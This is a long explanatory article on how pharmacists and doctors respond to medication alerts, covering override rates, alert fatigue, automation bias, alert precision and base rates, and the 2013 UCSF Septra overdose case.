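# How pharmacists and other clinicians respond to medication warnings: acceptance, override and over-reliance

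## How medication warnings work and how responses are judged

A medication error is a preventable mistake in prescribing, dispensing or giving a drug. Hospitals and pharmacies try to prevent these errors by having several people check each prescription in turn, and many also use software that compares the prescription with stored information about the drug and the patient. If the software finds a possible problem, it displays an alert, or flag. A doctor, pharmacist, pharmacy technician or nurse then decides how to respond, and may change the order or override the alert, which means going ahead despite it.

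Researchers who study these decisions worry about two opposite failings. Alert fatigue occurs when people who see many unimportant or mistaken alerts pay less attention to all of them. Automation bias occurs when people who come to depend on the software let its output replace their own checking.

### From the prescriber to the patient

A hospital medication order specifies one drug and its dose, route and frequency. The prescriber types it into an order-entry system, which can show an alert before the order is final. Some alerts interrupt the prescriber with a box that must be dismissed, sometimes with a reason. Passive alerts appear as a line of text beside the order and need no response.

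*Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) describes what happens next in a large American hospital. A pharmacist reviews the order against the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other drugs. On many wards, a cabinet releases the drug to the nurse only after the pharmacist has verified the order, with exceptions for urgent needs such as antidotes. At the bedside, the nurse scans barcodes to confirm the patient, drug, dose, time and route. If the drug is given by infusion, a "smart" pump can also issue warnings. The pump has soft limits, which the nurse can override after a warning, and hard limits, which the nurse cannot override.

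Other hospitals arrange the checks differently. Shermock and colleagues report that at Helsinki University Hospital, pharmacists verified only certain orders, in some units and on weekdays, and nurses could give a drug before a pharmacist had looked at the order. At the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, according to *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist*, the prescriber sees the alerts first. A pharmacy technician then follows written protocols to review every prescription that still has an alert, and passes unclear cases to a pharmacist. The risk of a prescriber's override therefore differs between hospitals, because in the American arrangement a pharmacist still reviews the order before the patient gets the drug, while in Helsinki the next person to handle it was often a nurse.

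A community pharmacy has fewer stages. For *The Hidden Role of Community Pharmacy Technicians in Ensuring Patient Safety*, Odukoya, Schleiden and Chui (2015) watched staff at five Wisconsin pharmacies, which handled between 120 and 400 electronic prescriptions a day. A technician takes the prescription from a queue and enters it in the patient's profile, sometimes by retyping it; one technician said this took about 30 seconds. The pharmacy's software can then screen the entry for allergies and interactions. Another technician picks the drug from the shelf, counts the pills and labels the bottle. Finally, the pharmacist checks the typed entry, the filled bottle, the interactions, any change of dose and the patient's history.

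Retyping medication directions can introduce errors. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, give the example of methotrexate, where typing "daily" instead of "weekly" can kill the patient. The bottle can also contain the wrong medication. In focus groups for *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors*, pharmacists described opening the bottle, checking the label and the drug's code number, and comparing the pills with a reference picture. Image-recognition software can make the same comparison and recommend that the pharmacist accept or reject the bottle.

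### Three kinds of checker

The established method for medication warnings is a list of fixed rules. A drug database records which drugs interact, which belong to the same allergy group and what the dose limits are for a given age or kidney function, and an alert appears whenever an order matches an entry. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) counted 39,286 alerts on 374,133 orders in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, or a little over one alert for every ten orders. Rules are easy to inspect and update, but they cover only the facts somebody wrote into them, so a dose limit triggers an alert even for a patient whose illness calls for the higher dose.

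Anomaly detection does not need such a list. Saria, Butte and Sheikh (2018) explain in *Better medicine through machine learning* that developers use past records to build a statistical model of what clinicians usually prescribe for similar patients. The software then flags orders that are very unlikely for the patient. A typical example would be a diabetes drug ordered for someone whose record shows no sign of diabetes. However, the software can also flag a correct treatment because it is rare, and a mistake that many prescribers make will look normal to it.

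Language models can check the free-text parts of a prescription. MEDIC, the system that Pais and colleagues built for Amazon Pharmacy, runs each time a technician types or edits the directions for a drug. It splits the prescriber's version and the technician's version into verb, dose, route, frequency and additional information, and flags any component that differs. A drug database supplies facts such as the correct route, and MEDIC halts if its own output conflicts with them. MEDIC also drafts directions. In a test on 1,200 prescriptions, a rival model trained on 1.5 million examples made about 1.5 times as many errors as MEDIC overall, but did better on the roughly 80% of cases where MEDIC produced an answer. MEDIC's overall advantage therefore came from halting on the remaining cases. When Amazon put MEDIC into its working pharmacy, errors that pharmacists had to send back for correction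 fell by 33%. However, the flags only show where the technician's version differs from the prescriber's, so a dose that the prescriber got wrong could pass. Broader designs give a model the whole prescription and drug information, and have it list possible problems for a pharmacist to judge.

### Why most flags can be false

Three measures describe how accurate a checker is. Recall is the share of real problems that it flags. Specificity is the share of sound orders that it does not flag. Precision is the share of its flags that point to a real problem. Precision is the measure clinicians notice, because it determines how often stopping to look at a flag is worthwhile.

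Take 1,000 orders, of which 50 have a problem, and a checker with 80% recall and 90% specificity. It flags 40 of the 50 problems and misses 10. It also flags 10% of the 950 sound orders, which makes 95 false flags. The clinician therefore sees 135 flags, 40 of them true, and precision is about 30%. If *p* is the share of orders with a problem (the base rate), *r* the recall and *s* the specificity, then

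precision = *rp* / (*rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)).

Now keep the checker exactly as it is and change only the base rate:

| Problems per 1,000 orders | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 88 | 89 | 50% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 2.3 | 1.8 | 99.8 | 2% |

The top and bottom rows are plausible. Odukoya and colleagues cite estimates of prescription error rates in community pharmacies ranging from 0.23% to 11%, so the same software's warnings could be right half the time in one setting and one time in fifty in another. To get back to 30% precision with 10 problems per 1,000 orders, the developers would have to raise specificity from 90% to about 98%. They could do this by flagging only the more certain cases, but that would normally lower recall.

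Base rates also matter when interpreting experiments. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2025), 24 of every 100 bottles held the wrong drug. The software rejected 22 of them along with 16 correctly filled ones, a precision of 58%. With the same recall and specificity, but the 1.5% dispensing error rate that Pais and colleagues quote, precision would be about 6%. The experiment needed a high error rate so that participants would meet enough errors, but this gave them far more reason to heed a rejection than pharmacists would have in a real pharmacy using equally fallible software.

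In 1997, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley described how people respond to automation in general. They argued that false alarms are a common cause of "disuse", their term for neglecting automation that could have helped, and that false alarms often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger is. They called relying on automation too much "misuse".

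### Four outcomes

Whether a response was good depends on whether the software was right. A clinician can accept or reject an output that is either right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The absence of an alert also counts as an output, since a clinician may take it to mean that the order is safe.

| | Clinician goes along with the software | Clinician goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Software right** | Fixes a real problem, or lets a sound order through | Overrides a valid alert, or blocks a sound order |
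| **Software wrong** | Obeys a false alert, or lets through a problem that raised no alert | Overrides a false alert, or finds a problem that raised no alert |

An override rate counts the good and bad entries in the right-hand column together. In the example of 1,000 orders, a clinician with perfect judgement would override 95 of the 135 flags, a rate of 70%. A clinician who accepted every flag would have a rate of zero but would needlessly change 95 sound orders.

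An override rate does not show whether physicians overrode the right alerts. In Park and colleagues' data from Seoul, three clinicians reviewed the patient records for 382 alerts and judged only 28 of the alerts relevant to the patient. Physicians had responded properly to 13 of those and overridden the other 15. Of the 354 irrelevant alerts, they had rightly overridden 340 and responded wrongly to 8, and the reviewers could not decide about 6. The override rate was 93%. A physician who overrode every irrelevant alert and no others would also have had a rate of 93%, although the actual physicians overrode more than half of the relevant alerts.

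These counts illustrate the method but are not estimates for the hospital, because Park and colleagues drew the sample from 20 alerts that physicians often overrode. The reviewers also had limited agreement. Their kappa score (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and only 0.28 on whether the response was right. Overrides themselves were hard to identify. The computer log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, but many physicians had deleted the order and then entered it again within 48 hours. Based on the totals, at least 155 of the 182 were really overrides. Published override rates range from 46% to 96%, according to the review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, and some of that variation may come from how researchers counted.

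### Automation bias and trust

The table's lower left cell holds the two errors that define automation bias. An omission error is missing a real problem because the system gave no warning. A commission error is acting on a warning or recommendation that is wrong. Both terms come from aviation research. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, applied them to drug alerts, where a commission error means withholding a safe medicine because of a false alert.

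The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, which meant keeping a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka writes that the experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail but the gauges never would. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave a wrong prompt for six other events, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

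The omission result is convincing because there was an unaided group. People also overlook things when they have no computer aid, and only a comparison of this kind can separate ordinary oversight from the effect of the aid. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it. The aid made them less vigilant but was still worth having, at least while it failed on only 12 events in 100.

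In one sense, these students trusted the aid too little, since they estimated that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) can help explain this by distinguishing trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour influenced by trust, but also by workload, self-confidence, the time available and the effort of using the automation. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level is called overtrust, and trust below it is called distrust.

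Whether clinicians accept medication alerts and how much they trust them have to be measured separately, because neither can be inferred from the other. A hurried pharmacist may accept one alert because that is the quickest way to clear the screen, and may override another from usually reliable software because this patient is an exception. Even among professionals, actions can differ widely from stated beliefs. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

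## An antibiotic overdose in San Francisco in 2013

In 2013, staff at a children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one. A doctor and a pharmacist had each dismissed an alert that correctly identified the overdose. A nurse doubted the dose but gave it after scanning a barcode.

Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and built his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor* around the case. Most other accounts repeat his findings, so they don't independently confirm them. The clinicians explained their decisions to him after the boy had been harmed. People who know how a decision turned out may misremember what they were thinking when they made it, so the clinicians' reasons are less certain than the sequence of events.

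### The right number with the wrong unit

The boy had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic condition that causes repeated infections and bowel problems. He had come to the hospital for a colonoscopy, a fairly routine procedure (Salber, 2015, *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*). Wachter said in a Lean Blog interview that the boy took one Septra tablet twice a day at home, and that everybody knew this was his dose (*Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare*, 2015).

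Doctors often calculate children's doses from body weight, so the order-entry system accepted either a total in milligrams or an amount per kilogram. The doctor, a resident, first ordered the Septra per kilogram. As Salber describes it, a pharmacist then asked her to change the dose to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160, meaning the total. But the hospital had configured the dose field to keep the last unit used, so the order became 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed.

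The order was for 160 mg per kilogram and each tablet contained 160 mg, so the dose was one tablet per kilogram of body weight. The boy's order came to 38½ tablets, which implies a weight of about 38.5 kg and a total of 6,160 mg. Some accounts, including UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), round the number of tablets up to 39.

At this point the doctor was relying on her own assumption that the field was set to milligrams, not on misleading information from a machine, and nothing had yet contradicted her. The general hazard was already familiar. Earlier that year, *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) had discussed weight-based dosing errors in children and the complacency that order-entry systems can encourage.

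### Two correct alerts

According to Wachter, in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, an alert warned the doctor that the order was an overdose, and she clicked out of it. A second alert appeared when the order reached the pharmacist, who also clicked out of it. This was the opposite of automation bias, because the boy would have been safe if either of them had heeded the alert.

Wachter blames the number of alerts. In one month, he says, UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts and its pharmacists received 160,000. The pharmacists' total averages about 5,300 a day, but Wachter does not say how many pharmacists shared them, so the load on each person is unknown. He also cites 2.5 million monthly alerts from intensive-care monitors, but the doctor and pharmacist were not responding to a monitor when they dismissed the Septra alerts.

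Wachter's explanation also depends on few of the alerts being useful, because a large number of alerts would not cause fatigue if most of them were. He gives no figure for the proportion that were useful, but he told Lean Blog that the alerts were "unbelievably over-exuberant" and that people stopped paying attention to them. The pharmacist was also working with three colleagues in a room the size of a motorhome.

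Fatigue may be only part of the explanation. The doctor had just typed the number a pharmacist had asked for, so she had reason to believe the order was right and the alert was wrong. In the pharmacy, too, 160 may have looked like the expected correction. Mark Graban, who interviewed Wachter for Lean Blog, recalled from the book that the pharmacist knew the doctor was good and assumed the strange dose was part of a new research protocol.

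The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the pharmacist dismissed the alert without taking it in, showing fewer alerts might have helped. If he read it and explained it away, he would probably have done the same on a quiet day, and the hospital would have needed a rule requiring him to call the doctor before approving so large a dose.

### The robot that packed the order

The approved order went to a pill-packing robot. The technology writer Nicholas Carr quotes Wachter's description of it on his blog, Rough Type. UCSF had installed the robot in 2010 for $7 million. It took drugs from stocked shelves, sealed them in barcoded packets and bound the packets together with plastic rings. A van then carried them to locked cabinets on the wards. The robot packed the boy's 38½ tablets on about six rings.

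No warning appeared at this step. The robot was built to pack what the order specified, and it did so correctly. A hospital pharmacist told Wachter that technicians only sorted the robot's packets by location, and that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check them because the robot was so accurate. But the robot was accurate only in matching the packets to the order. When the hospital dropped the check for packing mistakes, it also lost a chance for someone to notice that the order itself was absurd.

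Some UCSF staff still filled orders by hand. *The Robot*, from The Digital Doctor, describes a small pharmacy on the seventh floor where a label printed a few seconds after a pharmacist approved an order. A technician read the label, then poured the pills from a bottle or tore them from a strip. Wachter believes a technician pouring out 39 Septra tablets would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. Carr thinks a pharmacist or technician would "almost certainly" have noticed the error.

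They may be right, but the nurse later saw the same heap of tablets and gave them even though the quantity made her suspicious. A technician, though, would have had the pharmacist nearby and could easily have asked a question.

### What the barcode checked

The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar ward. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her and that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. In Wachter's telling, she also did not want to look dumb. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and she knew that a doctor and a pharmacist must have approved the order.

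She scanned the first packet, and the system showed a full dose of 39 tablets. She unwrapped them all, and the boy swallowed them. He had little reason to object, because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, according to Salber.

A bedside scan confirms only that the dose in the nurse's hand matches the order, though hospitals commonly say that it confirms the dose. The scan could have caught a wrong drug, a wrong patient or a missing tablet, but not a wrong order. Wachter told Lean Blog that he had not understood this until he analysed the case. At that stage, he said, the barcode's job is "to defend the order".

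Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little the nurse learned from the scan:

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × P(match | order wrong) / P(match | order right).

Packets that correctly follow an order will match it whether or not the prescriber got the dose right. The probability of a match is therefore close to 1 either way, and the scan does not change the odds that the order was wrong. If the nurse had thought before the scan that the dose was three times as likely to be wrong as right, she should have thought the same afterwards.

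The approvals by the doctor and the pharmacist were better evidence that the dose was right, since both were supposed to judge it. But this evidence was weaker than it looked, because each had clicked past an overdose alert. The nurse apparently did not know this. She told Wachter that the system around her "kept giving me signals that it was right".

Her response was a form of automation bias. Unlike Skitka's students who missed events, she noticed the problem unaided, but she then relied on the machine to settle her doubt. It was an omission error in that the system gave no warning at the bedside. It also resembled a commission error, because the scan indicated that another 38 tablets were needed and she gave them.

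Long experience with barcodes may have made this more likely. Wachter told The World that people defer to technology because they are used to its being "righter than we are". In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he recounts a related worry from Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar of health law, about doctors who are expected to catch the errors of an AI system that was right the last 20 times. Twenty successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a system that errs in one case out of ten has a 12% chance of being right 20 times in a row. However many correct scans the nurse had seen, they could not have shown that the order was right, because a scan tests only whether the drug matches the order.

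### Why several checks failed together

*Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (The Hospitalist, 2016) gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile. It first says that staff carried out the order because the record system showed everyone that the dose was correct. It later says that safety features flagged the dose each time and that a human decided at each point to keep it. Wachter's more detailed account fits the second explanation for the doctor and the pharmacist, who received warnings and dismissed them, and the first for the later steps, when the robot and the scanner treated the order as correct and the nurse received no alert.

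Wachter compares the failure to Swiss cheese, a common image in safety research. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and harm occurs when the holes line up. Having several safeguards greatly reduces the risk of an error if all of them check for it. Suppose a hospital has four checks, each of which independently misses one wrong dose in ten. Only one wrong dose in 10,000 would reach a patient. If two of the four checks never examine the dose, one in 100 would.

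Even that may be too optimistic, because the remaining checks were not independent. The same software alerted both the doctor and the pharmacist about the order, so its nuisance alerts could easily have got both of them into the habit of clicking through. The nurse's judgement was another check, but she set it aside partly because she believed the earlier checks had worked.

### The patient and the hospital afterwards

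The boy first complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over", The Hospitalist reports. Hours after taking the tablets, he had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He spent about an extra week in intensive care, Wachter told Lean Blog, and Salber writes that he ultimately recovered.

UCSF fired none of the staff. Wachter said it chose to discuss the case openly because hospitals across the country were having similar problems with their new systems. In a later proposal, UCSF's children's hospitals said medication and fluid errors were the largest category in their incident reports. A task force there planned training for prescribers, more support in the record system for ordering high-risk drugs, and better use of the drug settings in smart pumps. These plans address medication errors in general, so they don't show what the hospital did about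 the dose field, the robot or the barcode.

Wachter proposes going through the alerts one by one and removing any that people dismiss every time. He argues that an unnecessary alert does harm even when a clinician rightly dismisses it, because it adds to alert fatigue. But people also dismiss good alerts, as the physicians in Park and colleagues' study often did. If UCSF had removed its dose alert for Septra because everyone clicked through it, the doctor and the pharmacist would have had no warning.

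A hospital could instead make the system's response depend on how far a dose exceeds the usual maximum. *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts* (Balasuriya, Vyles and Bakerman, 2017) evaluates such a system in a children's intensive care unit, with stops that work like the soft and hard limits on a smart pump. The number of alerts rose after the unit introduced the system, yet prescribing errors fell, which suggests that a hospital can reduce errors without first reducing alerts. The study compared the unit only with its own past, so other changes may account for some of the improvement. Still, a hard stop on any dose at least ten times the usual maximum would have blocked the boy's order at the doctor's screen.

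### One case and the question of frequency

A single well-documented incident can prove that a sequence of failures is possible. The 2013 overdose showed that a nurse could give 39 tablets in place of one despite a barcode system, which a hospital manager might previously have ruled out. It also revealed specific features that other hospitals could look for in their own systems, such as a dose field that keeps the last unit used.

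This case cannot show how often such failures happen. Wachter chose it because it was extraordinary, and he would not have written a book about an order that a pharmacist corrected after reading an alert. The case also cannot show whether computers make hospitals more dangerous. Wachter told UCSF that patients are "far safer with computers than without them", a claim that depends on error rates with and without computers.

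Estimating how often large overdoses are ordered requires searching all of a hospital's orders, including those that ended harmlessly. Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues designed such a search at another children's hospital. They collected medication orders and dose alerts from June 2011 to May 2013, identified the large overdoses and examined how users had responded to the alerts. They also looked for causes in a test copy of the record system, reasoning that some large overdoses come from software design flaws that a hospital can fix.

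## How often clinicians override drug warnings, and how often they are right

Clinicians override most drug warnings, and there is little sign that the rate has fallen over two decades. Reviewers who later check the patients' records often find the overrides reasonable, including almost all of them for some kinds of alert.

### Override rates in practice

In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how doctors respond to drug alerts. In most of the nine that gave figures, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. At a teaching hospital in Birmingham, doctors overrode 27% of warnings about a serious overdose, compared with 93% of minor warnings about drug interactions, in which one drug changes the effect of another or adds to its dangers.

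McKnight's reported that nearly 3,000 doctors in three American states overrode more than 90% of almost 235,000 drug interaction alerts in the first nine months of 2006. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software there produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018), observers watched prescribers on three cardiology wards of an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts.

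Two recent meta-analyses estimate how often clinicians override drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found a rate of 79.8% (interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Neither average would be much use for predicting the rate at a particular hospital. In the 2024 analysis, the I² statistic was 100%, which means that practically all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance.

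### Which overrides reviewers approve of

To find out whether overrides were right, researchers usually sample them, write criteria for each type of alert, and have pharmacists or physicians apply the criteria to the patients' records. For example, an override might count as appropriate if the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction.

Much of this work comes from Boston. In outpatient clinics there, prescribers overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts between 2009 and 2011, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate. For inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 73.3% of alerts, and about 60% of overrides were judged appropriate. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital, prescribers overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts in 2016 and 2017. Two clinical pharmacists examined 2,448 of those overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate.

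Each study covered a different mixture of alerts, so the results don't show that prescribing judgement improves from the clinic to the intensive care unit. The next table breaks the results down by alert type and includes an earlier study of intensive care at Brigham and Women's. Most of the table's figures also appear in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. "Formulary" alerts suggest a drug from the institution's preferred list, and a dash means that the study did not cover that type or published no figure for it.

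| Overrides judged appropriate | Outpatients, 2009–11 | Inpatients, 2009–12 | Intensive care, 2009–11 | Intensive care, 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 94% | 83.4% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | – | – |
| Formulary | 57% | 82.5% | – | – |
| Interaction | 12% | 62% | 84% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26.4% | 57% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% | 27% | 87.5% |
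| Dose | – | – | – | 43.9% |

Reviewers consistently judged overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts to be appropriate. A duplicate alert can appear when a patient is switching from one drug to another, or needs two strengths of the same tablet to make up a dose. Allergy alerts often result from imprecise records. In the later intensive care study, 99 of the allergy overrides were for acetaminophen (paracetamol), but only 10 of those patients had a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. The others had reacted to a combination product, such as acetaminophen with oxycodone, and the software could not identify which ingredient had caused the reaction.

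Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) examined more than 150,000 allergy alerts and also found that reviewers approved of over 96% of the overrides. But when the recorded allergy was potentially life-threatening, the intensive care reviewers approved of only 69% of 29 overrides. In the Saudi hospitals, allergy overrides were among those that reviewers most often judged inappropriate. A hospital that switched off allergy alerts because of the Boston averages could therefore lose some of its most important warnings.

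The kidney row groups different alerts under one label. The share of overrides judged appropriate in intensive care rose from 27% to 87.5% between the two studies because the hospital had switched to software with worse kidney alerts. Staff had tailored the old system's alerts over years. The commercial replacement added warnings about potassium and magnesium, which made up half the kidney overrides and which the researchers considered clinically insignificant.

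The findings on drug interaction warnings are harder to explain. Reviewers judged 12% of outpatient overrides appropriate in one Boston study, but 68.2% in another, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covered primary care practices in the same three years. The second study sampled from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, who might be expected to make more inappropriate overrides. Different review criteria are the most likely reason for the gap. Among the overrides that the second study's reviewers judged inappropriate, 28.5% put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure and 21.5% at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of the chemical messenger serotonin.

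Some published estimates of how often overrides are appropriate rest on small samples. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts* gives a range of 0% to 95% for interaction alerts, but the 0% comes from a sample of 15. The Boston figures for dose and age alerts in intensive care come from 41 and 21 overrides. The result for kidney alerts among outpatients is firmer, because a separate team reported a similar one. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4% of 289 overrides appropriate.

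### What happened to the patients

Most overrides do no visible harm. In the three early studies that van der Sijs and colleagues found on this question, an adverse event followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Two of the studies also assessed whether the events were preventable. One found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides and the other found none.

The later intensive care study compared how often drug injuries followed appropriate and inappropriate overrides. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides. Reviewers who did not know how their colleagues had rated each override then looked for injuries that the drug had caused or might have caused. They found 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an injury were about six times as high after an inappropriate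 override.

This is the best evidence that the reviewers' verdicts are valid, but it is weaker than the ratio suggests. Only four of the 56 events were definitely due to the drug. Thirty-six were cases of a prolonged QTc interval, a measure of the heart's electrical recovery. A prolonged interval signals a risk of dangerous rhythms but is not itself an injury. The criteria for judging overrides also took account of the patient's starting QTc. A patient whose interval was already long was therefore more likely to have an override marked inappropriate, and also more likely to cross the researchers' 500-millisecond threshold whatever the doctor did.

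One patient already had a QT interval of 535 milliseconds on admission, and a prescriber overrode an alert about combining the sedating antidepressant trazodone with the HIV drug ritonavir. The patient's heart stopped, and the patient died a few days later. Reviewers thought the override might have contributed. Taken at face value, the published rates imply that roughly 43 of the 56 events followed overrides that the reviewers had approved, because there were far more of those, so even perfect responses to alerts would not have prevented most of the events.

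Controlled studies suggest that typical interaction alerts have modest effects. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies, with 43,413 patients, that compared care with and without the alerts. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions (odds ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit or a small harm, but it makes it hard to argue that every override of an interaction alert is a missed chance to protect a patient.

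### Why clinicians override

False alerts account for only part of the overrides. Van der Sijs and colleagues cite two studies in which 36.5% and 39% of alerts were false. More than 60% were therefore true in each study, yet in one of them doctors overrode more than 90% of all alerts. Reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the decisions to override a valid alert. Van der Sijs and colleagues conclude that an alert can be correct without being useful. For example, a doctor doesn't need a warning that two drugs together require blood tests if the tests are already booked.

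Whether clinicians override an alert seems to depend heavily on what they know about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before. They overrode 37 of the other 949, or 4%, as calculated from the published totals. Earlier use doesn't change the genetic result, but clinicians presumably reasoned that someone who had tolerated the drug would tolerate it again. That is sensible for an immediate reaction but less so for damage that builds up slowly. Rheumatologists overrode 57% of the alerts and emergency doctors 4%, perhaps partly because rheumatologists see more long-term users.

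*Knowing how clinicians make real-world decisions about drug-drug interactions* (2024), from the Regenstrief Institute, a health research organisation in Indianapolis, describes a study in which the institute's researchers interviewed clinicians for about an hour each about cases where they had noticed an interaction and acted to protect the patient. The researchers identified 19 cues that the clinicians used, including the type and degree of possible harm, how long the patient would take both drugs, conditions that raised the patient's risk, how badly the patient needed the drugs, and what made another drug safer. Many clinicians were surprised at how much had gone into a decision they had made very quickly.

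A simple interaction rule checks only whether both drugs are on the patient's medication list. If clinicians weigh 19 kinds of information, they will often have good reason to disagree with the rule's alerts. The Regenstrief team therefore recommends that alerts state when the harm would be expected, whether in days or years, and suggest safer drugs that fit the patient. However, the team chose only cases in which the clinician took action, so the interviews can't show which kinds of information lead clinicians to override alerts, or whether those who miss a dangerous interaction overlook some of these kinds.

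The same differences in knowledge make it difficult to remove alerts, because an alert that one doctor doesn't need may be useful to another. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, considered whether a hospital could safely switch off the interaction alerts that its doctors usually overrode. They found that switching them off for the whole hospital was problematic, because doctors differed in what they knew about the drugs and departments differed in how they monitored patients.

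Alert fatigue is a different kind of explanation, since it implies that the clinician has stopped weighing the information at all. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two versions of it. One is that too much information makes it hard to pick out what matters, and the other is that people become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times. The study used the records of 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of community clinics in and around New York, including 326,203 alerts about interactions and allergies and almost 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccinations and screening.

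The results were clearest for reminders. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit than their colleagues had an acceptance rate about 30% lower. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each additional five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. This is only weak evidence against workload as a cause, because a yearly total cannot show whether the clinician was rushed or interrupted when a particular alert appeared.

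Drug alerts were a poor test because these clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall. Nearly a third of the alerts were repeats. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. This is weak evidence of habit, because they overrode more than 99% of all drug alerts, and if the first override was right, the later ones probably were too. It is more telling that clinicians who accepted an alert the first time still overrode 58.4% of its repeats. They had evidently taken the first warning seriously, and many saw no need to act on it again.

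Clinicians may become desensitised to some alerts, but this is not a general rule. Ancker and colleagues found little support for desensitisation. Of six new reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline, and it was a flu vaccine reminder that would naturally become less relevant late in the season. Override rates for the genetic painkiller alerts also stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. However, van der Sijs and colleagues cite a Boston hospital where overrides of definite allergy alerts rose from 49% to 73% in five years. Ancker and colleagues also mention a trial in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

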